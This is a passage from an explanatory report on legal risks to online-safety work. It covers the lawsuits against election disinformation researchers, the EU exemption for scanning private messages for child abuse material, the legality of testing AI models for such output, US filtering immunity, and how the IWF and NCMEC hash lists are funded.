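- About 10% showed signs of involvement by federal officials, and more than 25% did once Weingarten added documents from a related lawsuit.
- Nearly a quarter began as reports from a federally funded clearinghouse for election officials. Federal officials sent dozens of the same reports directly to platforms.
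- The word "recommend", or a variant of it, appeared more than 100 times in the comments, which suggested to Weingarten that the researchers wanted platforms to act.
- The Democratic National Committee and the civil rights group NAACP had flagged posts, but no right-leaning group had.

One ticket concerned a tweet by President Trump about early voters changing their votes. The project and an official at CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, both reported the tweet to Twitter, which decided it broke no rules. Another tweet, about faulty voting machines, disappeared after an election official called it false, although the official conceded that old machines do have problems.

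The project's own report supports the critics on CISA's role in the project's origins. The idea came from students whom the Observatory had funded to intern at CISA, and the partners assembled their coalition "in consultation with CISA and other stakeholders". Stanford later denied that CISA had any involvement in creating it, which is hard to reconcile with that account. The partners also wrote that no federal agency had a mandate to correct election falsehoods, and that the First Amendment would probably rule out police action against domestic ones. The critics took this to mean that a private group was doing what the government legally couldn't. The House Judiciary Committee made the accusation in the subtitle of a November 2023 report, "How the Federal Government Partnered with Universities to Censor Americans' Free Speech".

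Stanford compared the researchers to a newspaper reader, who has a right to demand a correction that the editor has a right to refuse. It also explained that the figure of 22 million was a count, made after the election, of every tweet that mentioned one of the ten most viral stories, not the number of posts the researchers had flagged.

The newspaper comparison is weaker if an official backs the reader, because a company that fears regulation may treat a request as an order. The dispute is therefore about whether officials coerced the platforms, and whether they did so through the researchers. The platforms refused to act on 65% of the flagged addresses, which is good evidence that they didn't feel bound to obey, though it can't rule out pressure in a particular case.

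### Hines v. Stamos

America First Legal filed the suit in a federal court in Louisiana on 2 May 2023, on behalf of Jill Hines, co-director of Health Freedom Louisiana, and Jim Hoft, founder of the news site The Gateway Pundit. The defendants included Stamos, the Observatory's research manager Renée DiResta, Kate Starbird of the University of Washington, and several of the institutions involved. The suit also covered the Virality Project, in which the same partners had tracked rumours about Covid vaccines.

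The judge, Terry Doughty, was already hearing a related case in which two states and several individuals, including Hines and Hoft, accused the Biden administration of making platforms suppress their posts. On 4 July 2023 he ruled against the government and barred federal agencies from working with the Observatory. An appeals court lifted that ban in September. In June 2024 the Supreme Court threw out the case because the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning they hadn't shown the link between their injury and the defendants that a court needs to hear a claim. The justices didn't decide whether officials had gone too far, but they wrote that many of Doughty's findings appeared to be "clearly erroneous", according to *Plaintiffs Lack Standing to Sue Over Government Jawboning* (2024), on Eric Goldman's blog.

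That decision didn't end the suit against the researchers. In July 2024 an appeals panel asked both sides how it affected the case, as Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Censorship Case Faces 5th Circuit Standing Queries* (2024) reported. The defendants also argued that a Louisiana court had no power over people and institutions based elsewhere, but in December 2024 Doughty refused to dismiss the case on that ground and allowed discovery, in which each side can demand the other's documents and testimony. An America First Legal lawyer said in the group's *VICTORY* that he was confident the material would prove "active steps to censor citizens".

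Doughty dismissed the case on 1 July 2026. The fullest account is *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court* by DiResta (2026), a defendant who is openly hostile to the people who sued her but quotes the ruling at several points. Only one ticket from either project included Hines's posts, and an analyst had marked it out of scope.

Hines appealed, and the appeals court ruled against her on 24 November 2026. *Happy Thanksgiving! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (DiResta, 2026) quotes the judges' account of how her posts reached the researchers. On 8 September 2020, the Democratic National Committee sent the researchers more than 200 web pages and posts. One was a post by Hines urging her followers to lobby for an end to the Covid emergency. Facebook took action against her page within a day, and she argued from the timing that the researchers had tipped Facebook off. But discovery had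 produced no message about her between the researchers and Facebook, and Facebook had left that post up. Hines can still ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

Hoft had a better argument, because 19 tickets included material from his site and the researchers had sent some of those tickets to platforms. But Facebook had labelled one post hours before the researchers flagged it. Twitter suspended his account in February 2021, months after the researchers stopped monitoring the election, and nothing in the documents connected them with that decision. He didn't appeal.

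Doughty agreed with the defendants that discovery had "confirmed the absence of any factual basis" for concluding that either project had coerced a platform into censoring Hines or Hoft. Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* (2026), which strongly favours the researchers, reproduces a passage in which he also noted that Facebook had its own "longstanding content-moderation policies".

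Both courts dismissed the case because they lacked jurisdiction. Neither decided whether flagging posts alongside officials could violate the First Amendment, so another plaintiff with a clearer injury could raise the question again. Doughty accepted much of the censorship theory in 2023, and the appeals court upheld part of his order against the government before the Supreme Court reversed them. DiResta therefore goes too far when she writes that the theory has lost in every court that examined the evidence. But Hines and Hoft had more than three years and a court's help in getting documents, and they still couldn't show that the researchers had got any of their posts removed.

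### How the Observatory wound down

The Observatory had largely shut down by then. Its staff had faced a congressional investigation as well as the lawsuits. A House subcommittee chaired by Jim Jordan, an Ohio Republican, subpoenaed documents from Stanford and other universities. The subcommittee published the names of students who had worked on the project, which put them at risk of threats, according to Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled*.

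Stamos told the House Judiciary Committee in June 2023 that the investigation had cost Stanford "approaching seven figures" in legal fees. He said it had been "pretty successful I think in discouraging us" from studying the 2024 election. Hines and Hoft had sued only a month earlier, so their case can't account for much of those fees. Platformer reported that defending Stanford's staff and students against three lawsuits cost millions of dollars.

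Stamos left in November 2023. In June 2024 Platformer reported that Stanford hadn't renewed DiResta's contract and that other members of the eight-person team had been told to look for work elsewhere. The group would do no more election research. Jordan celebrated on X, posting "Free speech wins again!", according to Michigan Public's *A major disinformation research team's future is uncertain after political attacks*.

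Stanford denied that it was dismantling the Observatory. It said the work on child safety would continue under new leadership, along with an academic journal and a yearly conference. That was accurate but incomplete, because the Observatory had lost the work that had attracted the lawsuits. In December 2023, Stanford had promised that the group would keep studying influence operations.

DiResta blames the attacks for the loss of her job. The Observatory also had trouble raising money, but the attacks may have caused that too, by making donors wary. Stamos's testimony is the best evidence that legal costs mattered, because he described their effect a year before the group wound down. Stanford dropped the work that had brought subpoenas but kept the child-safety work, which few politicians object to, and this also suggests that legal costs mattered.

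### Why winning may not be enough

Closing the Observatory didn't release Stanford from Hines v. Stamos, which continued for another two years. A host that ends a project saves money mainly by avoiding the next case. If V is what a new study is worth to the host, C the cost of doing it, p the chance that it leads to a new lawsuit or investigation, and D the cost of responding, the host has a financial reason to go ahead only when:

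V > C + p × D

Suppose a university values an election study at $700,000 and can run it for $500,000. It sees a one-in-five chance of a case that would cost $3 million to defend. The expected legal cost is $600,000, which brings the total to $1.1 million, so the university drops the study. It would do so even if it were certain to win, because it wouldn't recover the $3 million.

Discovery can make up much of the cost of defending a lawsuit, because lawyers have to read years of emails and chat messages before handing them over and prepare witnesses to testify. In Hines v. Stamos, discovery took place before the court had settled whether it could hear the case. On appeal, Hines's lawyers argued that Slack or Zoom messages they had never requested might contain evidence. The judges rejected the argument, but the defendants still had to pay lawyers to answer it.

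Researchers also lose working time. If each member of an eight-person team spends one day a week answering subpoenas, the team loses the equivalent of 1.6 full-time staff. Public universities must also handle public-records requests, which critics can file in large numbers with little effort.

Insurance covers some of the bill, but many liability policies count lawyers' fees towards the maximum payout. After one expensive case, the insurer may charge more or refuse to cover the same kind of work. Foundations that fund research also don't want their money spent on lawyers, and may fear being subpoenaed themselves.

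The damage to a host's reputation is harder to measure. A university depends on politicians, alumni and federal funds for all its departments, so a dispute over eight people can affect thousands. DiResta says Stanford paid for a strong defence in court but didn't want to answer the accusations in public. In 2025, the cancellation of federal misinformation grants gave universities another reason for caution.

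DiResta believes the lawsuit was meant to exhaust the defendants. PEN America called it a "calculated attempt to silence academic research". America First Legal said it was defending its clients' freedom of speech. The group's motives are difficult to prove, but defending against a lawsuit costs just as much when the plaintiffs are sincere.

### Groups that carried on

The University of Washington's centre faced many of the same attacks but stayed open. Starbird was a defendant in Hines v. Stamos, and in 2021 the activist group Project Veritas sued both universities for defamation over one of the partnership's blog posts. A judge dismissed that suit in 2022, according to GeekWire (2024). In June 2024, as the Observatory was winding down, Starbird said that about 20 researchers at the centre were working on online rumours and would cover that year's election.

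When The College Fix, a conservative news site, asked about the Hines suit, a spokesperson for the university said it "stands behind" the centre's work. Stanford's press office didn't respond to the site, but Stanford did defend its researchers in court, including with a brief to the Supreme Court. So the two universities differed more in whether they wanted the work to continue than in legal support.

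The centre's work had also become easier to defend. The partnership that had passed posts to platforms stopped after the 2022 election, and Starbird described the centre's 2024 work as identifying rumours and quickly telling the public about them. Two universities are too few to show whether that change mattered more than the public support.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, published reports of growing racist and extremist content on Twitter, now X, after Elon Musk bought it in 2022. X sued the nonprofit on 31 July 2023, blaming the reports for tens of millions of dollars in lost advertising. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024 and wrote that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech", according to Kolodny's *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*.

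X appealed, so the costs continued. Judges had heard the appeal by the start of October 2026 and seemed sceptical, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. One doubted that a nonprofit could be liable for publishing true information, and another questioned X's claim for damages over the automated collection of its posts.

### What protects a monitoring group

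Some US states have laws against strategic lawsuits against public participation (SLAPPs), which are meant to silence people who speak on public issues. Under California's law, a defendant can ask a judge to strike out such a claim early in the case. The plaintiff must then show that the claim could succeed, and usually has to pay the defendant's legal fees if they can't show this. The Center for Countering Digital Hate used this law against X, according to RTTNews' *Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's Hate Speech Lawsuit Against CCDH*, and also asked the judge to dismiss the case on ordinary grounds. It won its first ruling in less than eight months, whereas the defendants in Hines v. Stamos waited 38 months.

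An early ruling can change a host's decision. If the university in the example expected a case to cost $500,000 instead of $3 million, the expected legal cost would fall to $100,000 and the study would be worth doing. But state laws of this kind generally don't apply to federal claims, such as the one Hines brought under the First Amendment. They also don't protect against a congressional subpoena, and Stamos singled out the cost of Congress's investigation.

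A legal defence fund pays for lawyers whom a defendant couldn't afford. Substack, a newsletter company, has such a programme for writers. Its lawyers represented the journalist Jeff Stein in a defamation case that a judge dismissed on 9 July 2026, according to the press-freedom group CPJ (2026). A similar fund for researchers would help small groups most. TrueMedia.org, for example, ended 2024 with less than half the money that Stanford had spent on the congressional investigation by June 2023. In the university example, a fund that paid 80% of a $3 million defence would cut the university's expected legal cost to $120,000, which would make the study worthwhile. A fund can run out, though, and it can't make up for the time researchers spend defending themselves.

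An indemnity, which is the host's promise to pay its staff's legal costs, protects researchers from personal ruin but not from losing their jobs, as DiResta found. To keep working, researchers also need the host to promise to fund the project for a fixed period, regardless of any lawsuits. Partners also need to agree beforehand who will pay. The Election Integrity Partnership was never a legal entity and relied on "good-faith agreements" between its members, who advised future projects to consider something more formal.

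Monitoring groups can also narrow what they do. If the researchers had never sent posts to platforms, Hines and Hoft would have had much less to sue over. Refusing tips from political parties and officials would have helped too, since Hines built her case on a submission from the Democratic National Committee. But both steps would make monitoring less effective. Platforms acted on about 1,700 of the addresses the project flagged, and a local election official is often the first person to know that a rumour about a polling station is false.

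Clear limits and good records help a group win a lawsuit. The analyst's note that Hines's posts were out of scope became evidence for the defence six years later. But it didn't stop her from suing, and critics used the same tickets to build their case in Congress. A group that only publishes its findings can also be sued. Project Veritas sued over a blog post, and X sued over public reports.

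## When can scanning or testing for abuse break the law?

Companies can break privacy law by scanning private messages for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and can break laws against CSAM by testing whether their AI models will produce it. The EU has a temporary exemption that allows scanning, but it lapsed for almost four months in 2026. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap said they would keep scanning during the lapse, and reports to the German police fell only slightly in its first two months.

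### The EU rule on private messages

The EU's 2002 ePrivacy Directive forbids companies to monitor people's messages without their consent. For years it didn't cover chat apps, internet calls or webmail, so companies that scanned those services only had to comply with the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. On 21 December 2020, an update to telecoms law brought those services under the directive, according to the *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026).

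In July 2021 the EU passed a temporary exemption for companies that voluntarily scan for CSAM or for grooming, an adult's attempts to win a child's trust for sexual purposes. The exemption lifts the directive's ban, but companies still need a legal basis under the GDPR. Google, for example, relies on protecting people's vital interests and on its own legitimate interests.

Lawmakers meant the exemption to last three years while they agreed on a permanent law, then extended it to 3 April 2026. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed another two years. Parliament voted for an extension on 11 March by 458 to 103, but with limits on scanning, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament approves Commission’s proposal to extend ePrivacy Directive derogation*. The Council, which represents national governments, wanted no changes. Talks failed on 16 March, and on 26 March Parliament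 voted against extending the exemption.

### Two gaps, and what happened to reports

The exemption lapsed in April, creating the second gap in five years. The first began in December 2020, when the directive's wider scope took effect.

| | First gap | Second gap |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 21 December 2020 to 2 August 2021 | 3 April to 31 July 2026 |
| Large companies | Facebook stopped scanning messages in the EU, while Google and Microsoft continued | Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap said they would continue |
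| Reports | EU reports to NCMEC fell by about 58% | Reports to the German police fell slightly |

IWF gives the 58% as the fall over 18 weeks. NCMEC (2026) describes it as the reduction until the exemption was in place.

Facebook's decision probably explains most of that fall, because its owner, now called Meta, finds far more of this material than the other companies that report to the Commission. In 2024 Meta identified 1.5 million items of CSAM involving EU users, while Microsoft identified about 5,800 and Google 1,824, according to the European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025).

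In 2026 Meta was one of the four companies that promised to continue. NCMEC hasn't published an EU-wide count for the second gap, and its latest country data, released in May 2026, end with 2025. The best available figures come from Germany's federal police, the BKA, which received 91,242 reports from NCMEC between January and May 2026, according to the Bundestag's *Drucksache 21/6731* (2026), an official answer to a member of parliament. That is about 18,200 a month, up from roughly 17,100 a month in 2024.

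The German total covers three months before the lapse and two after it, so a fall after the lapse might not show. But in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, an article for the digital-rights site netzpolitik.org, Meister (2026) put the rate in late June at more than 500 reports a day. If the rate was also that high in April and May, those two months brought at least 30,500 reports. The first three months would then have averaged at most 675 a day, so the daily rate fell by no more than about 26%.

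Before the lapse, the BKA warned of a "drastic" drop in reports. Afterwards it told Meister that the numbers often fluctuate and that it had so far found no concrete link to the lapse. The German figures also include material from public posts and stored files, which the lapse didn't affect, so reports from private messages may have fallen further than the total.

Reports can also fall sharply while scanning is legal. The number of files in NCMEC's reports about the EU dropped from 5.24 million in 2022 to 2.65 million in 2024, though the exemption was in force throughout. Meta's count fell by 58% between 2023 and 2024, as much as all EU reports had fallen in the first gap. Meta began to encrypt Messenger chats by default in December 2023, which probably explains part of the drop. Encryption also left Meta with fewer messages to scan when the second gap began.

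### Was it legal to keep scanning?

Manaud's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue to voluntarily detect CSAM* reports that the European Commission refused to comment on whether the four companies' plan was legal. The Commission did say that child protection "should not be subject to autonomous business decisions by companies".

Even child-protection groups described the law differently. NCMEC wrote that platforms were "no longer able" to detect CSAM voluntarily, while IWF says the law doesn't explicitly prohibit it. Meister reports that the companies relied on other grounds, such as the Digital Services Act or their own terms of service. Those grounds look weak, because the Digital Services Act leaves the ePrivacy Directive in force, and accepting long terms of service may not count as consent to monitoring. According to the 2026 regulation, companies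 have also been unable to rely on the GDPR alone since December 2020.

*Platforms face EU legal 'gray zone' to continue scanning for child abuse content* (Tar, 2026) reports that lawyers said the companies were in a legal "gray area". A company of Google's size can pay for a court case, but a small messaging service might stop scanning to avoid one. In March, LinkedIn and TikTok had joined the large companies' appeal for an extension, but IWF doesn't list them among those that promised in April to continue scanning. This doesn't show that either company stopped.

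### The exemption until 2028

Tar (2026) reported in *Online platforms could regain EU legal basis to voluntarily detect child abuse* that the EU had to pass a new regulation because the old one had already expired and couldn't be extended. The new one, Regulation 2026/1881, took effect on 31 July 2026. Under its final article, it expires on 3 April 2028.

Scanning remains voluntary, and companies that use the exemption must meet several conditions:

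- They must use the least intrusive technology available. Tools that scan text may look for patterns that suggest abuse but may not work out what a conversation is about.
- A person must confirm any newly found image, or any suspected grooming, before the company reports it.
- Users must be able to complain to the company and go to court.
- Companies must publish yearly figures, including their error rates.

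Requiring human confirmation matters most for AI-generated images, because a company can automatically report a match with a known image but must pay someone to look at each new image.

The exemption doesn't cover audio or any message to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipient read a message. The words "will be" appear to exclude a method that IWF favours, which checks a picture on the sender's device before it is encrypted. The Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026) records that Parliament amended the two articles that now contain the encryption exclusion.

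The Commission must report within 18 months, by the end of January 2028, on how well the new exemption works. That is about nine weeks before the exemption expires. If there is still no permanent law by then, lawmakers will have little time to use the findings before they decide whether to extend it again.

### The privacy case and the child-protection case

The first privacy objection to scanning is that companies scan the messages of so many innocent people. In 2024 Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide and identified about 26,000 as CSAM, or roughly one in 370,000. The regulation itself says that voluntary scanning interferes with every user's privacy.

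In the talks on a permanent law, the Council wanted to let companies choose whether to scan all users, while Parliament wanted to require scanning, but only of suspects (Meister, *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, 2026). Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament, told AFP that undercover police work and removing publicly accessible material would protect children better (CP24, *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers*, 2026).

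Errors are another concern, and error rates vary widely with the technology. Google's reviewers rejected 10 of the 1,834 items that its hash matching flagged in 2024, or about 0.5%. At Yubo, a social app for young people, moderators took no action in 13% of the cases its software flagged as grooming. Meta reported an error rate of 0.12%, but counted only decisions it reversed after a complaint, which leaves out anyone who was wrongly flagged and didn't appeal. Microsoft said it had too little data to calculate a rate.

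Critics also point out that about 40% of the reports that reached the BKA in early 2026 didn't concern a crime under German law. Meister calls such reports false. Some may be, but a report can also fall outside German law because American law defines illegal images differently. The 40% therefore doesn't measure how often scanning software makes mistakes.

The child-protection argument for scanning is that it finds abuse nobody would otherwise report. Neither the sender nor the recipient of an abuse image is likely to tell the police, and the child may not know the image exists. Scanning also supplies new images for the hash lists. If the law allowed only hash matching, companies would miss most new AI-generated images. They would also miss offenders the police hadn't yet noticed if the law allowed them to scan only suspects.

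The evidence on effectiveness is weak on both sides. The European Commission concluded that thousands of children had been identified during the period it studied, but many countries sent incomplete or late figures, or none. It called the data "insufficient to provide a definitive answer" on whether the benefits justify the intrusion, but added that nothing indicated they didn't. With so little data, that lack of contrary evidence does little to support the exemption. The companies also didn't say whether they had used the least intrusive technology or assessed the privacy risks beforehand, as the law required.

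A permanent exemption is easier to justify for hash matching than for scanning text, because hash matching makes few mistakes and looks only for known images. The case for scanning text is harder to judge. NCMEC's grooming reports about the EU rose from 7,691 in 2022 to 106,069 in 2024, which could reflect more grooming, better detection, or both.

Both sides want an end to temporary rules. In May 2022, the Commission proposed a permanent law that would have forced some companies to scan. The Council removed that requirement in late 2025 and proposed making voluntary scanning permanently legal, according to *An Uncertain Path Forward* (2026), a summary by the law firm Freshfields. Negotiations were continuing when the new exemption passed in July 2026.

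### Apple's plan to scan photos

People have objected both to Apple's plan to scan photos and to its later decision not to. In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones in the United States would check photos for known CSAM before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. The phone would compare each photo's hash with a list of hashes from child-safety groups. Apple would be able to examine the matches only after an account had about 30. A reviewer would then look at the pictures and report any CSAM to NCMEC.

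Security researchers and civil-liberties groups objected that a government could order Apple to search for other images, such as political posters. Apple said it would refuse. But a company that has built such a system can no longer tell a government that the search is technically impossible, and a court might not let it refuse.

In September 2021, Apple paused its plan to scan iCloud photos. It dropped the plan in December 2022, when it also announced optional end-to-end encryption for those photos. It later explained that scanning everyone's stored photos could create new openings for data thieves and lead to demands for wider surveillance.

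In December 2024 a woman whose abuse images had circulated for years sued Apple in a federal court in California, arguing that the company had announced a way to protect victims and then failed to use it. Her lawyers said that 2,680 people might qualify for compensation. US law sets minimum damages of $150,000 for each victim, so if all of them qualified, the total would be $402 million, or about $1.2 billion if the court tripled it. West Virginia's attorney general sued Apple separately in February 2026 over CSAM on iCloud.

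Two federal laws are obstacles to suits of this kind. One requires companies to report CSAM but not to look for it. The other, Section 230, generally protects online services from liability for what their users store or post. The plaintiffs therefore have to argue that Apple's own product design caused the harm.

Congress had a practical reason not to make scanning compulsory. The US Constitution restricts searches by the government, but usually not searches that a private company chooses to make. If the law forced companies to scan, a court could treat them as agents of the police and exclude the evidence they found without a warrant, making it harder to convict offenders.

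### Why testing an AI model can be a crime

Before releasing an image generator, a responsible company would want to know whether it can produce CSAM. But a test that produces CSAM creates an illegal image, because legality depends mostly on the image rather than the tester's reasons.

In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it a crime to create an indecent "pseudo-photograph" of a child, which includes a computer-generated image that looks like a photograph. The Act provides a defence for people who need to make such an image to prevent, detect or investigate crime, but a company testing its own product can't be sure that a court would accept it.

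US federal law on child sexual abuse material covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from a real child, and altered pictures of an identifiable child. Someone accused of possession has a defence if they had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. That may protect a person who finds an image by accident, but it is of little use to a company that tests a model repeatedly. The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that some wholly virtual images are protected speech, but a tester can't know beforehand whether a model will produce images of that kind.

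To solve this, the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill in November 2025 that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the IWF, to test models under strict conditions. The power depends on further regulations, so the amendment alone doesn't protect any tester. The same bill contained a new offence of possessing an AI tool made to generate CSAM, which gave testers another reason to want clear permission.

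When Britain announced its plan, US federal law had no equivalent. A company could ask federal prosecutors for an informal assurance, but that wouldn't bind the states, which have their own laws against CSAM.

An offender could exploit an open exemption for "research" by claiming to be a researcher. Authorising only named organisations avoids this risk, and the government can require them to store results securely and look after the staff who see them. But independent researchers may find it hard to get permission, which would leave much of the testing to companies with a financial interest in a good result.

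### US immunity for reporting abuse

American companies that find CSAM have much clearer protection than European ones. US privacy law expressly lets them disclose the contents of messages with their required reports to NCMEC. They also have immunity from most lawsuits and criminal charges over how they report the material and preserve the evidence. The immunity doesn't cover intentional misconduct, malice or certain kinds of recklessness.

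This protection encourages companies to report doubtful cases, because failing to report can lead to a fine and an honest mistake has few consequences for them. Such mistakes harm the people they report. The New York Times described in 2022 how Google had reported a father who photographed his young son's swollen genitals for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account. The EU's exemption gives users of messaging services more protection, since a company that relies on it must offer a complaints procedure.

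### US immunity for filtering tools

Section 230(c)(2) of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects filtering in two ways. An online service isn't liable for acting in good faith to restrict material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". A company that gives others the technical means to restrict such material isn't liable for doing so either, and this part of the law doesn't mention good faith.

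In 2009, the federal appeals court for the western states applied the second protection broadly in Zango v. Kaspersky. Zango offered free videos and games to people who installed software that showed them advertisements. Kaspersky's security program blocked Zango's software as harmful, and Zango sued. The court ruled for Kaspersky because the program gave users the means to block material that Kaspersky considered objectionable. One judge agreed with the result but warned that a company could misuse this protection to block its competitors.

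The same court faced that problem ten years later in Enigma v. Malwarebytes. Both companies sold security software. In 2016 Malwarebytes changed its criteria and began to flag Enigma's products as potentially unwanted programs. Enigma said Malwarebytes did this to take its customers. The court ruled in 2019 that the immunity doesn't protect a company that blocks a rival's software for anticompetitive reasons. It didn't decide whether Malwarebytes had done so, but it allowed Enigma to try to prove it.

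The case went back to a lower court, which dismissed it again. In 2023 the appeals court revived part of it, holding that calling a competitor's program "malicious" or a "threat" could be a false statement of fact under advertising law. By then Malwarebytes had been defending itself for more than six years. An allegation about motives makes it harder for a judge to apply the immunity at the start of a case.

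The two rulings suggest that American law gives more protection to companies that block harmful material than to companies that label it. If a platform uses a toxicity classifier to hide insults, both the platform and the classifier's maker have a good claim to immunity. The maker of a deepfake detector that wrongly labels a politician's real video as fake has a weaker claim, because the label is the maker's own statement and doesn't restrict access to anything. The maker can reduce its legal risk by giving a probability that the video is fake and publishing the detector's error rates.

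In the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, Congress added a narrower immunity for intimate images. A platform that removes a reported image in good faith isn't liable for the removal, even if the image turns out to be lawful.

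## Why have abuse-image hotlines and hash lists lasted?

Two nonprofits, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States, have worked against child sexual abuse images online since the 1990s. Technology companies' fees fund most of the IWF's work, and the US government funds most of NCMEC's. Both maintain hash lists that companies need and that few other organisations could legally compile.

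### The IWF, NCMEC and PhotoDNA

The IWF runs a hotline where anyone can report a web page anonymously. By 2024 it had been taking reports for 28 years, according to its *Trustees' Report & Financial Statements*. An analyst checks each report by hand. If the page shows abuse, the IWF works with companies to take it down and adds the images' hashes to its list.

In 2025, analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) assessed 451,210 reports and confirmed that 311,610 of them contained or led to child sexual abuse material, according to the IWF's *Annual Report 2025*. In 2024, only 987 of 291,273 confirmed reports involved material on British servers, so the IWF relies heavily on companies abroad.

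NCMEC opened in 1984 to help find missing children. In 1998 it started the CyberTipline, which takes reports of online child exploitation from the public and from companies, which US law requires to report it. The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, about 99% of them from companies, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. NCMEC adds information to the reports and makes them available to police. Only 9% of the year's reports concerned users in the United States, because American platforms have customers all over the world.

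Microsoft's PhotoDNA has lasted even though companies can choose other hashing software. Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Minimum Child Safety Measures for Online Platforms* lists several alternatives from Google and Meta, some of them open source. PhotoDNA has probably lasted partly because organisations have already built lists with it, and those lists are hard to move to another hash function. Demand evidently continues, since the Tech Coalition, an industry group, says in its *2025 Year in review* that it plans to support sublicensing PhotoDNA.

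Hash lists also stay useful much longer than deepfake detectors. A detector trained on last year's fakes may miss this year's, but the hash of an old photograph still matches copies of it. An analyst's decision about one file can save work for years because old files keep circulating. NCMEC describes one child whose abuse images have circulated for 20 years and have appeared more than 1.4 million times in material sent to it. Only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that companies reported in 2025 were unique.

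### Who pays

The two nonprofits get their income from almost opposite sources. The figures below come from IWF's *Trustees’ Annual Report & Accounts* and NCMEC's *Financial Statements*. NCMEC's total excludes $5 million in investment returns. About a third of its spending goes to its casework on exploited children.

| Source of income | IWF, year to March 2025 | NCMEC, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Members' subscriptions | £4.86m (69%) | None listed |
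| Government | £0.53m (7%) | $50.2m (72%) |
| Other grants, partnerships and gifts | £1.42m (20%) | $18.4m (27%) |
| Events, interest and other | £0.24m (3%) | $0.8m (1%) |
| Total | £7.05m | $69.4m |

The IWF had 210 members and an average of 75 staff. Members paid about £23,000 each on average, while the organisation cost about £7 million to run, roughly 300 times as much. A company willing to spend that much on its own list would still have to collect and store illegal images, which the law generally forbids.

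Subscriptions have also been steadier than gifts. In the year to March 2025, the IWF's subscription income rose by 9%, while its donations fell by 61% because the previous year's total had included a gift of Microsoft software licences. Members also pay in advance. At the end of the year, the IWF held £3.4 million in subscriptions and licence fees for later periods, about 70% of a year's subscriptions.

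The British government's £526,000 was specifically for hashing images in the police's Child Abuse Image Database. Nominet, which runs the .uk domain registry, gave another £795,000, partly for the hotline and partly for new technology. These grants let the IWF do more than its members pay for, but it could run a smaller hotline without them.

NCMEC had about 520 employees and 950 volunteers in 2024, according to Siviq. It can't easily charge companies for reporting, since the law requires them to report. Instead, the US Department of Justice offers it a grant that nobody else can apply for. The one posted in September 2025 was worth up to $42,976,147, according to HigherGov's *OJJDP FY25 National Center for Missing and Exploited Children* (2025). GrantExec's *OJJDP FY25 National Center for Missing and Exploited Children Invited to Apply* connects this exclusivity with NCMEC's role in federal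 law as the national clearinghouse.

Congress has a practical reason to keep funding NCMEC. If it closed, companies would still be legally required to report abuse images but would have nowhere to send the reports.

### Blocking a picture without sending it

Suppose a 16-year-old girl has sent a nude picture to someone who now threatens to post it. Take It Down, NCMEC's service for images of minors, works like this:

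1. She opens the Take It Down website and selects the picture on her phone.
2. Her phone calculates the hash. The picture stays on the phone, and she doesn't have to give her name.
3. NCMEC receives the hash and adds it to a list for participating platforms.
4. The platforms compare that list with what their users post.
5. If a platform finds a match, it can check the picture and remove it under its own rules.

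A parent or another trusted adult can also use Take It Down on a child's behalf, according to Meta's *New Updates to Help Prevent the Spread of Young People’s Intimate Images* (2023). StopNCII follows the same steps for adults, and its hashing technology made Take It Down possible.

Take It Down didn't need an organisation of its own because NCMEC, which runs it, already had staff, a budget and contacts at the platforms. The first platforms to take part were Facebook, Instagram, Yubo, Pornhub and OnlyFans, according to Fox Business' *Facebook, Instagram backing new 'Take It Down' platform for minors*. In 2025 the service received more than 130,000 submissions covering over 273,000 images and videos.

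StopNCII has helped to protect two million images, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online*. Like the Take It Down total, this figure counts the images people asked platforms to block. It doesn't measure how many copies the platforms found, or how many of the images anyone had tried to post.

The girl's picture can still spread on sites that haven't joined, in encrypted messages or in heavily cropped copies. The person threatening her may also use a "nudify" app to make a fake nude from a clothed photograph of her, and she can't submit that fake unless she has a copy. The centre that promotes StopNCII named wider use by platforms as a priority for 2026. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act now adds a legal duty to remove reported images.

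British children can also use Report Remove, which the IWF runs with the helpline Childline. With this service, an IWF analyst does see the picture. Young people made 1,894 submissions in 2025, up 66%, according to CEOP Education's *IWF Annual Report 2025*. Of the 2,078 reports the IWF received through its services for children that year, analysts confirmed 1,261 (about 61%) as criminal, according to IWF's *Types of Reports*.

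A platform can trust a hash more if an analyst has checked the image, but some children may not want a stranger to see it. About four in ten reports also didn't meet the legal test. Take It Down accepts partly nude pictures that might fail that test, but platforms then have to make the judgement themselves.

NCMEC also contacts companies directly when it learns where an abuse image is, and it keeps sending notices until the company deals with the content. It sent more than 172,000 notices in 2025, and images and videos came down after an average of 2.6 days. That average can't include content that never came down, so it makes removal look somewhat faster than it is.

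### What generative AI has added

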